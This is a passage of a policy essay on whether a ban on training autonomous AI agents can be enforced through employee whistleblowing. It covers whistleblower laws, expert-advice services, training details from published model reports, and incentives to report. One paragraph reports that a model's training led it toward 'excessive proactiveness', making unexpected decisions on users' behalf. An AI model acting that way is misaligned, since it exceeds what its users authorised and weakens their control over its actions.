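Employees' reports matter because the state has few other ways to learn of violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

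Still, a clear rule does not help employees who cannot see the relevant facts. An engineer may know the cap on one team's episodes but not the total FLOP of the run, which could be spread over several data centers. A clear rule also does not protect anyone from being fired for reporting. It may even discourage some reports, since an employee alarmed by a post-training run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would know that the run is under the limit and might conclude there is nothing to report. Under a broad ban on training agents, the same employee could at least argue that the run was a violation.

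If the inference is right, employees should report a larger share of the violations they see, because fewer of them will stay quiet when unsure what the rule means. Researchers could not easily measure that share, since nobody would know how many violations went unreported. They could more easily test whether clear rules reduce sincere disagreement. They could give engineers the same training records and ask them to apply a FLOP limit, a list of events and a ban on autonomous agents. The engineers should agree most often about the FLOP limit, if they have the total and a formula for counting it. Authorities should also be able to check reports faster under a FLOP limit, since an inspector could compare the recorded total with the advance report before the run ended, without first deciding what kind of system the company was building.

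## The case for protecting and advising the unsure employee

The third group thinks that employees should not have to work out whether anyone has broken the rule. American banks must report suspected money laundering, and investigators then establish whether it occurred. In the same way, a colleague who saw the cap go from 50 actions to 500 could report the facts and let an authority decide whether the company was training an agent. The colleague would need legal protection in case the suspicion was wrong, and would benefit from being able to consult an expert before reporting.

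### How a court judges a belief

Many whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if an investigation finds no violation. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a July guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) call a belief reasonable if a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise in equivalent circumstances" would share it. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

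Suppose that a ban on training autonomous agents is in force. The colleague reports the engineer's run to an authority, the company fires the colleague, and the colleague sues. A court would go through roughly these steps:

1. It establishes what the colleague knew at the time, such as the new cap and a planning document about a product that works overnight without supervision.
2. It asks whether the colleague really believed that these facts showed a violation. Someone who invented the accusation to hurt a rival would fail here. Ganz and Koch would still protect someone who disliked the rival but believed the accusation.
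3. It asks whether a reasonable engineer with similar training and the same facts would have believed it too.
4. It checks that the law covers the colleague, the subject of the report and the person who received it.
5. It asks whether the report contributed to the firing. Under California's SB 53, the employee has to show that it probably did. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee anyway.

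The court can complete all five steps without deciding whether the run was illegal, so the colleague can still win even if inspectors conclude that the model was only a tool.

This makes the lack of an agreed definition less of a problem for people who report. Since practitioners disagree about what an agent is, many competent engineers could conclude that a system taking 500 actions in a row is one. More mistakes may even be excusable under a vague ban than under a precise one. If the law set a limit of 200 actions, an employee who knew this and reported a cap of 150 as a violation would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

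### Who and what the laws protect

The California Legislature limited SB 53's whistleblower protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Engineers who train coding models might not qualify.

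The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. The section does not currently protect an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids. If a tool-only rule became law, section 1102.5 would protect employees who reported that a company had broken it.

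Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close that gap nationally. As Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors without requiring them to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation or a security vulnerability. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, such conduct includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was coming.

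The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group of people but is tied more closely to lawbreaking. It protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act adds its own provisions to the list. A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the directive's scope, so someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about the scope is still protected. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach. If the EU limited training episodes to 200 actions, an employee could therefore report a company that linked three episodes of 200 to get around the limit.

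| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US proposal) | Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and people who help them |
| What they can report | Substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's duties for developers | AI-related lawbreaking, substantial and specific dangers, security vulnerabilities | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |
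| What they must believe | "Reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of these | "Reasonably believes" that the conduct is one of these | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within scope |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Government officials, people inside the company | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
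| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not law | In force; the AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date for covering breaches of its own rules |

The American bill is still in a Senate committee, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It is too early to say how well SB 53 works because California's attorney general does not have to produce the first summary of employees' reports until 2027.

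None of the three would clearly protect the colleague today. No law bans the engineer's run, and a longer cap on a coding model is hard to present as a substantial and specific danger, let alone a catastrophic one. All three would offer more protection if a tool-only rule existed, though SB 53 would protect reports of violations only if the legislature added the rule to the duties it covers.

### A narrow ban with broad protection

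Legislators can choose the scope of a prohibition (what a company may not do) separately from the scope of protection (what an employee may report without punishment). For instance, they could ban only training episodes longer than 200 actions but protect anyone who reports a serious danger of any kind.

With this combination, an employee alarmed by a training run just below a FLOP limit could still report the danger. The authority might be unable to punish the company, but it would learn of a danger the limit didn't cover and could ask legislators to change the limit.

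Ganz and Koch want the scope of protection to be as open as possible, covering warnings about dangers to public safety, health or national security however the harm might arise. SB 53 protects warnings about a catastrophic risk only if the harm would come about in one of the few ways the law lists. LawAI, writing about a draft of SB 53, gave the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. Hundreds of people could die, but an employee who reported the risk would probably have no protection. The final law does not list conventional explosives either.

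Protection for employees can be broader than the prohibition because it imposes much less on a company. A company that has to obey a vague ban may give up legitimate research because it cannot tell what is legal. But as Bullock and Arnold point out, it can comply with the federal bill simply by not retaliating against people who make lawful disclosures. The main risk is that a disgruntled employee could use a very broad law as cover for passing trade secrets to a competitor. The bill reduces this risk by protecting disclosures to government officials and people inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups.

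AIWI has not settled how far protection should extend beyond those recipients. Its proposed amendments to the federal bill would protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch's guide advises against protecting public disclosure in American laws because doing so would be unprecedented there.

Even broad protection does not cover every worry. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports about "highly speculative future harms" will probably not qualify under the federal bill, and much of the case for a tool-only rule concerns such harms. An employee might think that training on 500-action tasks will lead, after several more generations of models, to systems that nobody can control. Even if the employee is right, this might not count as a substantial and specific danger from the current training run. The employee would then need to point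 to a prohibition, so the wording of the ban would still matter.

### What companies promise

Some companies already say they protect more than reports of lawbreaking. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their whistleblowing policies explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they aren't certain. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer the questions on whistleblowing.

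OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, including scenarios in which people lose control of a model. The colleague could therefore raise the longer episodes internally at any of the three without first finding a rule against them. xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations, so a colleague there would have much less to rely on.

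These are the companies' own descriptions, and Anthropic and xAI had not made their policies public when they answered. A company that promises to protect reasonable beliefs also judges, at least at first, whether a belief was reasonable, and its managers may have approved the training run in question. OpenAI and xAI said their policies set no specific deadlines for acknowledging a report, giving updates or resolving it, so a run could finish before the employee heard anything.

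### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

An employee who is unsure may want an outside opinion before reporting, but describing the problem to an outsider could break a confidentiality agreement. AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a service for people in this position. The employee writes a question that leaves out confidential facts and anything that could identify the company, then submits it anonymously over Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. AIWI helps refine the question and choose independent experts, who must agree to confidentiality terms before seeing it. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

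AIWI illustrates this with Tom, an employee at an imaginary company that does not publish its model evaluations, the tests of what its models can do. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him replace this question with more general ones: what should a lab consider when deciding whether to publish, in which circumstances should it publish, and what have leading labs done? Three weeks later, Tom has the experts' answers and can apply them to facts he never disclosed.

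The colleague could do the same. They could ask what distinguishes training an autonomous agent from training a coding assistant, and how much the length of an episode matters, rather than whether a change from 50 actions to 500 is agent training. An expert might reply that length matters less than whether the model picks its own tasks and whether anyone reviews its work along the way. The colleague, who already knows the project, could then check its plans for those features.

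The method works less well if the answer depends on a detail that the employee cannot reveal. AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable teammate who read the question could tell who sent it. On a small team, a question about coding models and episodes of 500 actions might identify the sender, but omitting those details might make the answer less specific. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Gathering answers can take several weeks, although AIWI tries to work faster if necessary.

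Once the employee is satisfied with the answers, AIWI can also introduce them to a support organization that can hear confidential details under legal privilege. A lawyer who knows about the 500 actions can give more specific advice than an expert who doesn't, but the lawyer may know less about reinforcement learning.

### An official adviser

A government body could combine the two kinds of knowledge. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose that an AI whistleblower office include advisers who help potential reporters judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They point out that violations of AI rules may not be clear-cut. For example, an employee may struggle to tell whether a system is potentially high-risk before anyone has released or used it. A tool-only rule would raise the same difficulty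 because the violation would occur during training.

Beri and Baker's advisers would have an easier job than the treaty division that would answer questions about the boundaries of banned research, because they would only have to say whether the employee had good grounds for suspicion, not whether the project was allowed. They could do so even if they were unsure about the project itself.

The employee would still need permission to give an adviser the facts. LawAI explains that since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A request for advice about a ban already in force might qualify, but a legislature that created an advice body could remove the doubt by explicitly protecting such requests.

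### What if the court disagrees?

A court rules on whether a belief was reasonable only after the employee has reported and the employer has retaliated. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee complained that her supervisor had read out a sexual remark from a job applicant's file and laughed about it with another man. She said the district later punished her for complaining. The US Supreme Court ruled against her, partly because no reasonable person could have believed that this single incident broke the law against workplace discrimination. Under that law, harassment had to be severe or pervasive, which is a matter of degree, as autonomy would be under a ban on agents. An employee who reports a sincere concern can therefore lose protection by misjudging a broad standard.

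The employee may also stand to lose a lot of money. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. Winning in court might not make up for losing such a job. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that California's new law does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress.

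Better remedies would make a dispute less harmful to employees. SB 53 already lets an employee seek a court order against retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. Ganz and Koch would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, include lost equity in compensation, and let foreign workers stay in the country temporarily. But these measures mostly help employees whose belief a court accepts as reasonable, and an unsure employee wants to know before reporting whether a court will accept theirs.

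A legislature could solve this problem by making the official adviser's opinion binding. If the colleague described the facts honestly and the adviser found reasonable cause, no court could later call the belief unreasonable. Beri and Baker do not propose this, but there are precedents. The EU directive allows national law to let authorities certify that a person qualifies for protection. American taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a private ruling on a planned transaction, and the agency generally has to honor the ruling if they described the transaction accurately.

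Binding opinions would be worth little if the advisers could not form one. If the law banned "autonomous agents" without defining them, the advisers would have the same text as the colleague, and five experts might give five answers. Such disagreement might help the colleague, since it shows that informed people can see the run as a violation, but how much it helps depends on the wording of the test. In *Breeden* the Court asked what a reasonable person "could have believed", and a belief that half of all experts share would pass easily. Under Ganz and Koch's version, the test is what a reasonable person *would* believe, and an even split does not clearly satisfy that. Anyone drafting protections to accompany a vague ban should therefore prefer "could".

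Another reply is that an advice body would learn from experience. It could publish anonymous summaries of its answers, and after a few dozen cases, employees would have a rough idea of what counted as grounds for suspicion. The first people to ask would benefit least. Advisers might also find nearly every case arguable and so conclude that there was reasonable cause. Employees would then be safe, but the authority might receive a report whenever a team lengthened its episodes. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and many people think it has too few staff to sort through them.

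Even a perfect system of this kind would do more for the colleague than for the engineer, because the colleague needs only a reasonable suspicion, while the engineer has to decide whether to start the run. Ganz and Koch would protect employees who refuse orders that require breaking the law. To use that protection with confidence, an engineer told to raise the cap to 500 would need to know whether doing so was illegal, and "you have reasonable cause to suspect it" would only partly answer that question.

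## Can staff tell tool training from agent training?

An engineer might be unsure whether to start a run because the company is hiding part of the project. Suppose instead that the company hides nothing. The engineer can read all the code, training data, settings and product plans, and only has to say whether the work trains a tool or an agent.

Few developers publish enough detail to try this on a real project. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team built six models and released their weights, training data and code. The largest has 375 billion parameters and comes close to some commercial models on tests of agent work. The team openly set out to build agents, but a company that only wanted a coding assistant would do much of the same work.

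### Examples of correct software calls

A model first has to learn to call outside software correctly. The K2 Team took tasks from a database of occupations and had a language model turn them into workplace requests that need several programs to complete. Some requests left out one to three essential details, so that the model attempting them would have to ask. A second model attempted the requests, and the transcripts became training examples. A program screened all such transcripts for errors, such as calls to software that didn't exist. In earlier runs the team had checked less, and the resulting model often made up calls.

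Only the data changes at this stage. The training code is the same, and the model still learns to predict the next piece of text, as it did with web pages. Any useful assistant needs such data, since even a chatbot that looks up the weather has to call the weather service properly. But the K2 Team also mixed in 2.3 million transcripts of a coding agent exploring projects, editing files and running tests. These went through the same checking program and the same training code. An engineer could tell an agent's transcript from a simple lookup by reading it, but the code has no setting that turns agent training on.

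### Short coding problems checked by tests

Reinforcement learning does change the code. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate copies on different kinds of work and then merged them. One copy practiced reasoning on 7,500 hard problems, mainly in mathematics, science and programming, and answered each in a single response. It tried each problem 16 times, and a program scored the coding answers. The team then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

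advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and that of the failing ones less likely. If all 16 get the same score, there is nothing to compare, so the team discards the group.

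The data now consists of problems and a way to check answers, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model outputs an answer and a person decides what to do with it, so this is tool training by almost any definition.

### Repairs across a whole code base

The K2 Team built longer tasks from changes that programmers had already made to public software projects. It restored each project to its state before the change, wrote a description of what the change should achieve, and hid the tests. The model has to find the relevant files, edit them and run commands, often over many turns, and scores 1 if the tests pass at the end. The team produced about 64,000 of these environments and used the best 38,000 for reinforcement learning.

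The formula is the same as for single answers. It also gives every attempt equal weight, regardless of length. The training code skips the text the software sent back, so the model learns only from what it wrote.

Some settings do change, and *K2-Horizon* gives them for several of the copies. One of these copies practiced office work by writing and running code, at first over about 20 turns per task and later over about 14.

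| Setting | Single-answer reasoning | Following chat instructions | Office work over many turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| Tasks per batch | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Maximum length, in tokens (pieces of words) | 64,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Penalty for faulty software calls | None listed | None listed | Yes |

An engineer who saw only the 128,000-token limit could not tell the office agent from the copy trained to follow instructions in a chat.

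The sandbox, a sealed environment where the model's commands run, would be more revealing. It comes with a loop that returns each result to the model and prompts it for the next command, and an engineer could easily see whether a project has one. But the loop would be the wrong limit for a tool-only rule, because a coding assistant also needs one to run tests before it shows anyone its work. The loop is needed whether the model is capped at 50 actions or 500.

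A higher cap also doesn't always mean a more ambitious task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and the engineer's model was running out of actions before its code worked. Teams may also raise limits many times, so there may be no single edit that turns a project into agent training. *KLong* (2026), for example, describes training a model for extremely long tasks by extending its time limits in stages.

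Even the length of a session can depend on how someone assembles the data. The K2 Team gave a model between 3 and 27 successive changes to make to the same project and started a fresh session for each. It then joined the transcripts into one conversation for training. One could say that a person directs every step, since each change begins with a new request from a user, but also that the K2 models are learning to work for hundreds of actions on code that keeps changing.

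### Hours of work with copies of itself

For its longest coding tasks, the K2 Team reused the environments it had built for repairs, with the same sandboxes and hidden tests. It changed three things:

- The instructions now described several pieces of work that the model had to combine.
- The time limit in the main run was four hours.
- The model could call a new function that started a copy of itself in a fresh session, either to investigate a question or to make one limited change.

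The model was free to ignore this function, and the copies could not start copies of their own.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did this work. The K2 models learned delegation from 3,041 transcripts of Kimi K3 and its copies rather than by practicing it through reinforcement learning. The training code therefore trained them to predict text again, as it had with the examples of correct software calls. The transcripts contain about 132 million tokens, while this phase of training used 330 billion for the largest model. An engineer with access to everything could find the transcripts, but would have to know to look for them.

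Delegation is much easier to spot when a developer trains it by reinforcement learning. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team describes training a model to direct "sub-agents", which are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-agents' tasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part discourages the model from doing everything itself, and the second discourages it from starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Anyone who read this code would know that the company was rewarding a model for delegating, which a code-completion tool doesn't need to do. But the team gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the quality of the result, as it does for a short coding problem.

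### What a model can learn from short tasks

Two experiments suggest that training only on short tasks, which an engineer might do in the hope of avoiding a violation, may not keep a model from learning to handle long ones.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that followed the same rules and needed the same kind of reasoning but took different numbers of actions. For example, a Sudoku puzzle with 40 empty cells takes more moves than one with 10, but the rules are the same. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, and WebShop, a simulated online store. According to labindex, an online index of AI research, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked their results on a model with 4 billion.

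Making the tasks longer was enough to make training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues stabilized it by reducing the horizon, for instance with "macro actions" that bundle several moves into one. The models trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks, which the researchers call "horizon generalization". A company might therefore shorten its episodes for purely technical reasons and get a model that is better at long tasks. However, since a macro action contains several moves, an episode with fewer actions is not necessarily a smaller task.

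The other experiment used school mathematics. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked word problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one chain, a girl's babysitting pay becomes the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They scored only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of chains the model solved after training.

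| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of up to 2 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Chains of up to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved about 69% of pairs (0.828 × 0.828). It solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require a separate skill, such as keeping track of earlier results, and that practice on single problems does not teach it. Practice on pairs taught some of it, since the model then solved more chains of three, four and five problems. After training on chains of up to five, the model also improved from 5.1% to 10.5% on problems from a difficult mathematics competition,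 and from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles.

This training would look harmless to an employee. The model receives a question about wallets and letters, answers it in one response, and never runs a command. The training would almost certainly be legal under a rule against training agents. Yet it is meant to improve reasoning over many dependent steps, which a long-running agent also needs. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes a similar method, so the approach is not unique to one laboratory.

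The evidence is limited, though, because the models were small and the best still failed on nine out of ten chains of five problems. Practice on single problems barely helped with longer chains, so a team that trains only on single problems may not be building much long-horizon ability. *h1* also measured reasoning, and a model that can carry a number through five calculations may still be poor at running a software project.

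*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports weaker transfer. After learning from examples to complete every four-step task, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. It had solved no eight-step tasks before training, so some ability did carry over to longer tasks.

Abilities also carry over between kinds of work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained on long office tasks improved on two software engineering tests, although it had not been trained on software engineering. The K2 Team's largest model improved from 37.8% to 46.1% on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, after reinforcement learning on other kinds of tasks. However, both models' training already included work over many turns, so these results are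 not evidence that tool training alone produces an agent.

An engineer can therefore describe the training tasks accurately and still be wrong about what the model will be able to do. Tests would reveal the mistake only after some of the training was done. By then, the engineer may have already broken a law that forbids training that produces long-horizon ability. An engineer can also obey a law that forbids training on long tasks and still produce some of that ability.

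### Agents made by software added after training

A company can also turn a tool into an agent without training it any further. It needs a harness, which is the software that runs a model and connects it to other programs. A simple one works like this:

1. It sends the model a goal and a list of permitted commands.
2. The model replies with a command.
3. The harness runs the command without asking anyone.
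4. It adds the result to the conversation and asks the model for another command, until the model replies that it has finished.

A competent programmer could write a basic harness in an afternoon. Better harnesses also save notes, so that work can continue after the conversation grows too long for the model to read. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes work that fits in a model's context from work that a harness extends beyond it.

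*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that gives a model a lasting workspace for running code, memories of earlier attempts and the ability to start sub-agents. The harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive games, from 30% to 95.5%. An engineer who looked only at the model's training records would not see this change.

A team that kept every training episode short could truthfully say it trained a tool, even if someone later ran the model all night as an agent. A rule about training would not cover that agent unless the rule also covered harnesses, and product engineers or customers would be the ones who could report the agent.

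A training rule is still useful despite this gap, because a harness works much better with a model that has practiced using one. In about one in eight attempts on Terminal-Bench, the K2 Team's model at first responded to slow programs by sending interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row, when it often only needed to wait. Reinforcement learning on other tasks barely reduced these loops. They nearly disappeared once the team trained the model on examples from the harness that the test uses, and the model's score rose from 46.1% to 70.2% over that phase of training. A company that could not train on such examples would probably have a worse agent.

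Such practice is also easy to find in the training code. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the coding model KAT-Coder varied the harness during reinforcement learning so that the model would not depend on a particular one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "harness distillation", which trains a model to do by itself what it previously needed a harness to do. An engineer who found either technique could be fairly sure that the company wanted the model to work on its own for many steps, although a coding assistant that runs tests might also benefit from them.

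### The clear cases at both ends

Supporters of a broad ban can accept all of this and still think that staff would recognize the violations that matter most. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, even if nobody is sure whether it covers roller skates. On this view, staff could likewise report a clear violation even if they couldn't classify borderline cases.

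Developers' descriptions partly support this reply. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning and for agentic tasks, so somebody at the company had to decide which tasks belonged in each. Kimi's announcement of Kimi K3 describes a 48-hour run in which the model designed a computer chip on its own. It also warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks. Engineers who worked on that training would probably not need a statutory definition to know that they were building an agent.

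Companies choose labels such as "tool training" and "agent training" for their own convenience. The GLM-5 developers put tool calling, coding agents and general-purpose agents in a single category of training examples. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) lists "general, agentic, and coding domains" separately. An engineer assigned to coding could therefore conclude that agents were another team's job, even though the finished model can write software for hours with little supervision. Companies would probably also use the word "agentic" less if a law attached penalties to it.

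Four imaginary projects show where the clear cases end.

| Project | Training | Product | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function writer | Single answers to programming problems, checked by tests | Shows a programmer one function at a time | Plainly permitted |
| Bug fixer | Repairs in a sandbox, up to 50 actions each | Proposes a repair and waits for approval | Probably permitted |
| Overnight maintainer | The same repairs, up to 500 actions each | Works through a list of bugs overnight and installs the repairs | Uncertain, perhaps forbidden |
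| General worker | Tasks lasting many hours in software, research and business, with a reward for directing copies of itself | Pursues a company's goals for days without approval | Plainly forbidden |

An ordinary engineer could classify the function writer and the general worker, because all the features of each project support the same classification. The function writer has no loop, takes no actions and leaves every decision to the programmer. The general worker is given long tasks in many fields and rewarded for delegation, and nobody supervises the product step by step. The engineer could misjudge one of these features and still classify the project correctly.

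The bug fixer and the overnight maintainer each have some features of a tool and some of an agent. The bug fixer chooses dozens of actions by itself, which sounds like an agent, but a person assigns the bug and approves the repair. The overnight maintainer installs its own work, but it only repairs software, and the proposed ban is on *general* agents. Careful engineers could classify these projects differently, depending on how much weight they gave to the number of actions, the range of tasks and the approval at the end.

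The reply that some cases are clear is therefore right about the extremes, but how much it helps depends on how many real projects are near them. Coding products that work over many turns are closer to the middle, and much of the training in *K2-Horizon* would be useful for both the bug fixer and the general worker. If most commercial work is like this, staff will often be unsure whether a project is a violation, even though they could recognize an extreme one immediately.

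A company can also move gradually from tool training to agent training. It might raise the cap from 50 to 100, then to 200 and 500, add office tasks the next month, and later remove the approval step because customers find it annoying. An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one might never see a violation. A legislature could help by writing a few examples of permitted and forbidden work into the law, so that engineers could compare the whole project with them. An engineer should be able to tell once the bug fixer had become a general worker, but by then much of the forbidden training would already have taken place.

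A product plan can help place a project between these ends, as it would for the two teams that raised the same cap for different purposes. But companies often train a model before deciding everything they will sell with it. The engineer could then read every file in the project and still not know whether the run was legal.

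## Does a vague rule keep employees silent?

A colleague who can't tell whether the overnight maintainer is legal could report it anyway, ask for advice, or say nothing. Supporters of measurable limits expect a vague rule to make silence more common. The colleague might think the project breaks the law but doubt that an authority would agree, or might sincerely come to believe that it's legal. Legal protection could help a colleague who has doubts, but it wouldn't help one who sees no violation.

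No ban on training agents exists, so no researcher has observed either effect under one. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, a dispute over virus research, and what employees of AI companies say about raising concerns in general.

### Doubting that an authority would agree

Suppose the colleague treats a report as a gamble. Reporting pays if

p × B > C + (1 − p) × F

In this formula, p is the chance that the authority agrees there was a violation. B is the value of a confirmed report to the colleague, including the satisfaction of having stopped something dangerous. C is the cost of reporting, such as strained friendships and a stalled career, which the colleague pays whatever the authority decides. F is the extra cost if the authority disagrees, such as a reputation for false alarms. Solving for p gives

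p > (C + F) ÷ (B + F)

With illustrative values of 100 for B, 30 for C and 40 for F, the right-hand side is 70 ÷ 140, so reporting is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.5.

Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 40% chance that an inspector would call the run with 500 actions agent training. The expected benefit of reporting is 40 and the expected loss is 54 (30 plus 60% of 40), so the colleague says nothing, despite thinking the run might well be illegal. If the law capped episodes at 200 actions, the chance might be 95%. The expected benefit would be 95 and the expected loss 32, so the colleague would report.

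Other changes can have the same effect as clearer wording, or cancel it out.

| Situation (illustrative) | B | C | F | Reporting pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.50 |
| The law fully protects mistaken reports | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A safer channel makes any report less costly | 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.36 |
| The authority often confirms violations but does little about them | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0.78 |
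| Any report ends the employee's career | 100 | 110 | 40 | Never |

The colleague who put the chance of a violation at 40% would report even under the vague ban if employees were fully protected when mistaken. Legislators can make up for some vagueness by providing that protection. But rewriting the rule will not help if the drawbacks of reporting outweigh the value of a confirmed report, as in the last row, because even an employee who is certain of a violation will then keep quiet.

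Under the formula, a precise rule could also reduce reporting. For a run just under a numerical limit, p would be close to zero. Under a broad ban, p might be 35% for the same run, which would be enough to justify a report if the law protected mistaken ones. How much a precise rule increases reporting overall depends on how many worrying projects are over the limit and how many are just under it.

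The formula is useful mainly because it separates doubt about the rule from fear of the consequences, which surveys often mix together. Employees do not calculate like this, and most would struggle to estimate p.

### Coming to believe that nothing is wrong

The formula doesn't describe a colleague who has concluded that the run is legal. A colleague can reach that conclusion through good-faith rationalization, by sincerely persuading themselves that a rule permits a doubtful act. They might reason that the model only fixes bugs, that a person chose the list of bugs, and that 500 is just a technical setting. All three points are true, and a colleague whose shares gain or lose value with the product has a reason to find them convincing.

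In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested how uncertainty affects selfish choices. One participant, the dictator, could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for another participant, or $5 for each of them. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, dictators still saw that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the recipient would get. Half the time, the recipient's amounts were the same as in the original game. The other half, they were swapped, so A was better for both people. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 44% didn't. Among dictators whose hidden amounts matched the original game, only 38% chose the equal split.

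Many dictators who would have shared if they knew the consequences therefore preferred not to know. An employee might similarly avoid opening the planning document that explains what the longer episodes are for. But the experiment had only 19 dictators in the open version and 32 in the hidden one, and these dictators could resolve their uncertainty with one click. If the law itself is vague, an employee might read every document and still be uncertain.

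*Stretching the Truth* (2002), by Maurice Schweitzer and Christopher Hsee, is closer to that situation because participants could not remove the uncertainty. They played sellers of a used car without knowing its exact mileage. Those who had a wide range of possible mileages gave buyers more favorable figures than those who had a narrow range. Schweitzer and Hsee attribute this to "elastic justification", meaning that a favorable claim is easier to justify when more values are plausible. A vague word might work the same way. An engineer would find it hard to call 500 actions "under 200", but could more easily call them "a bounded task".

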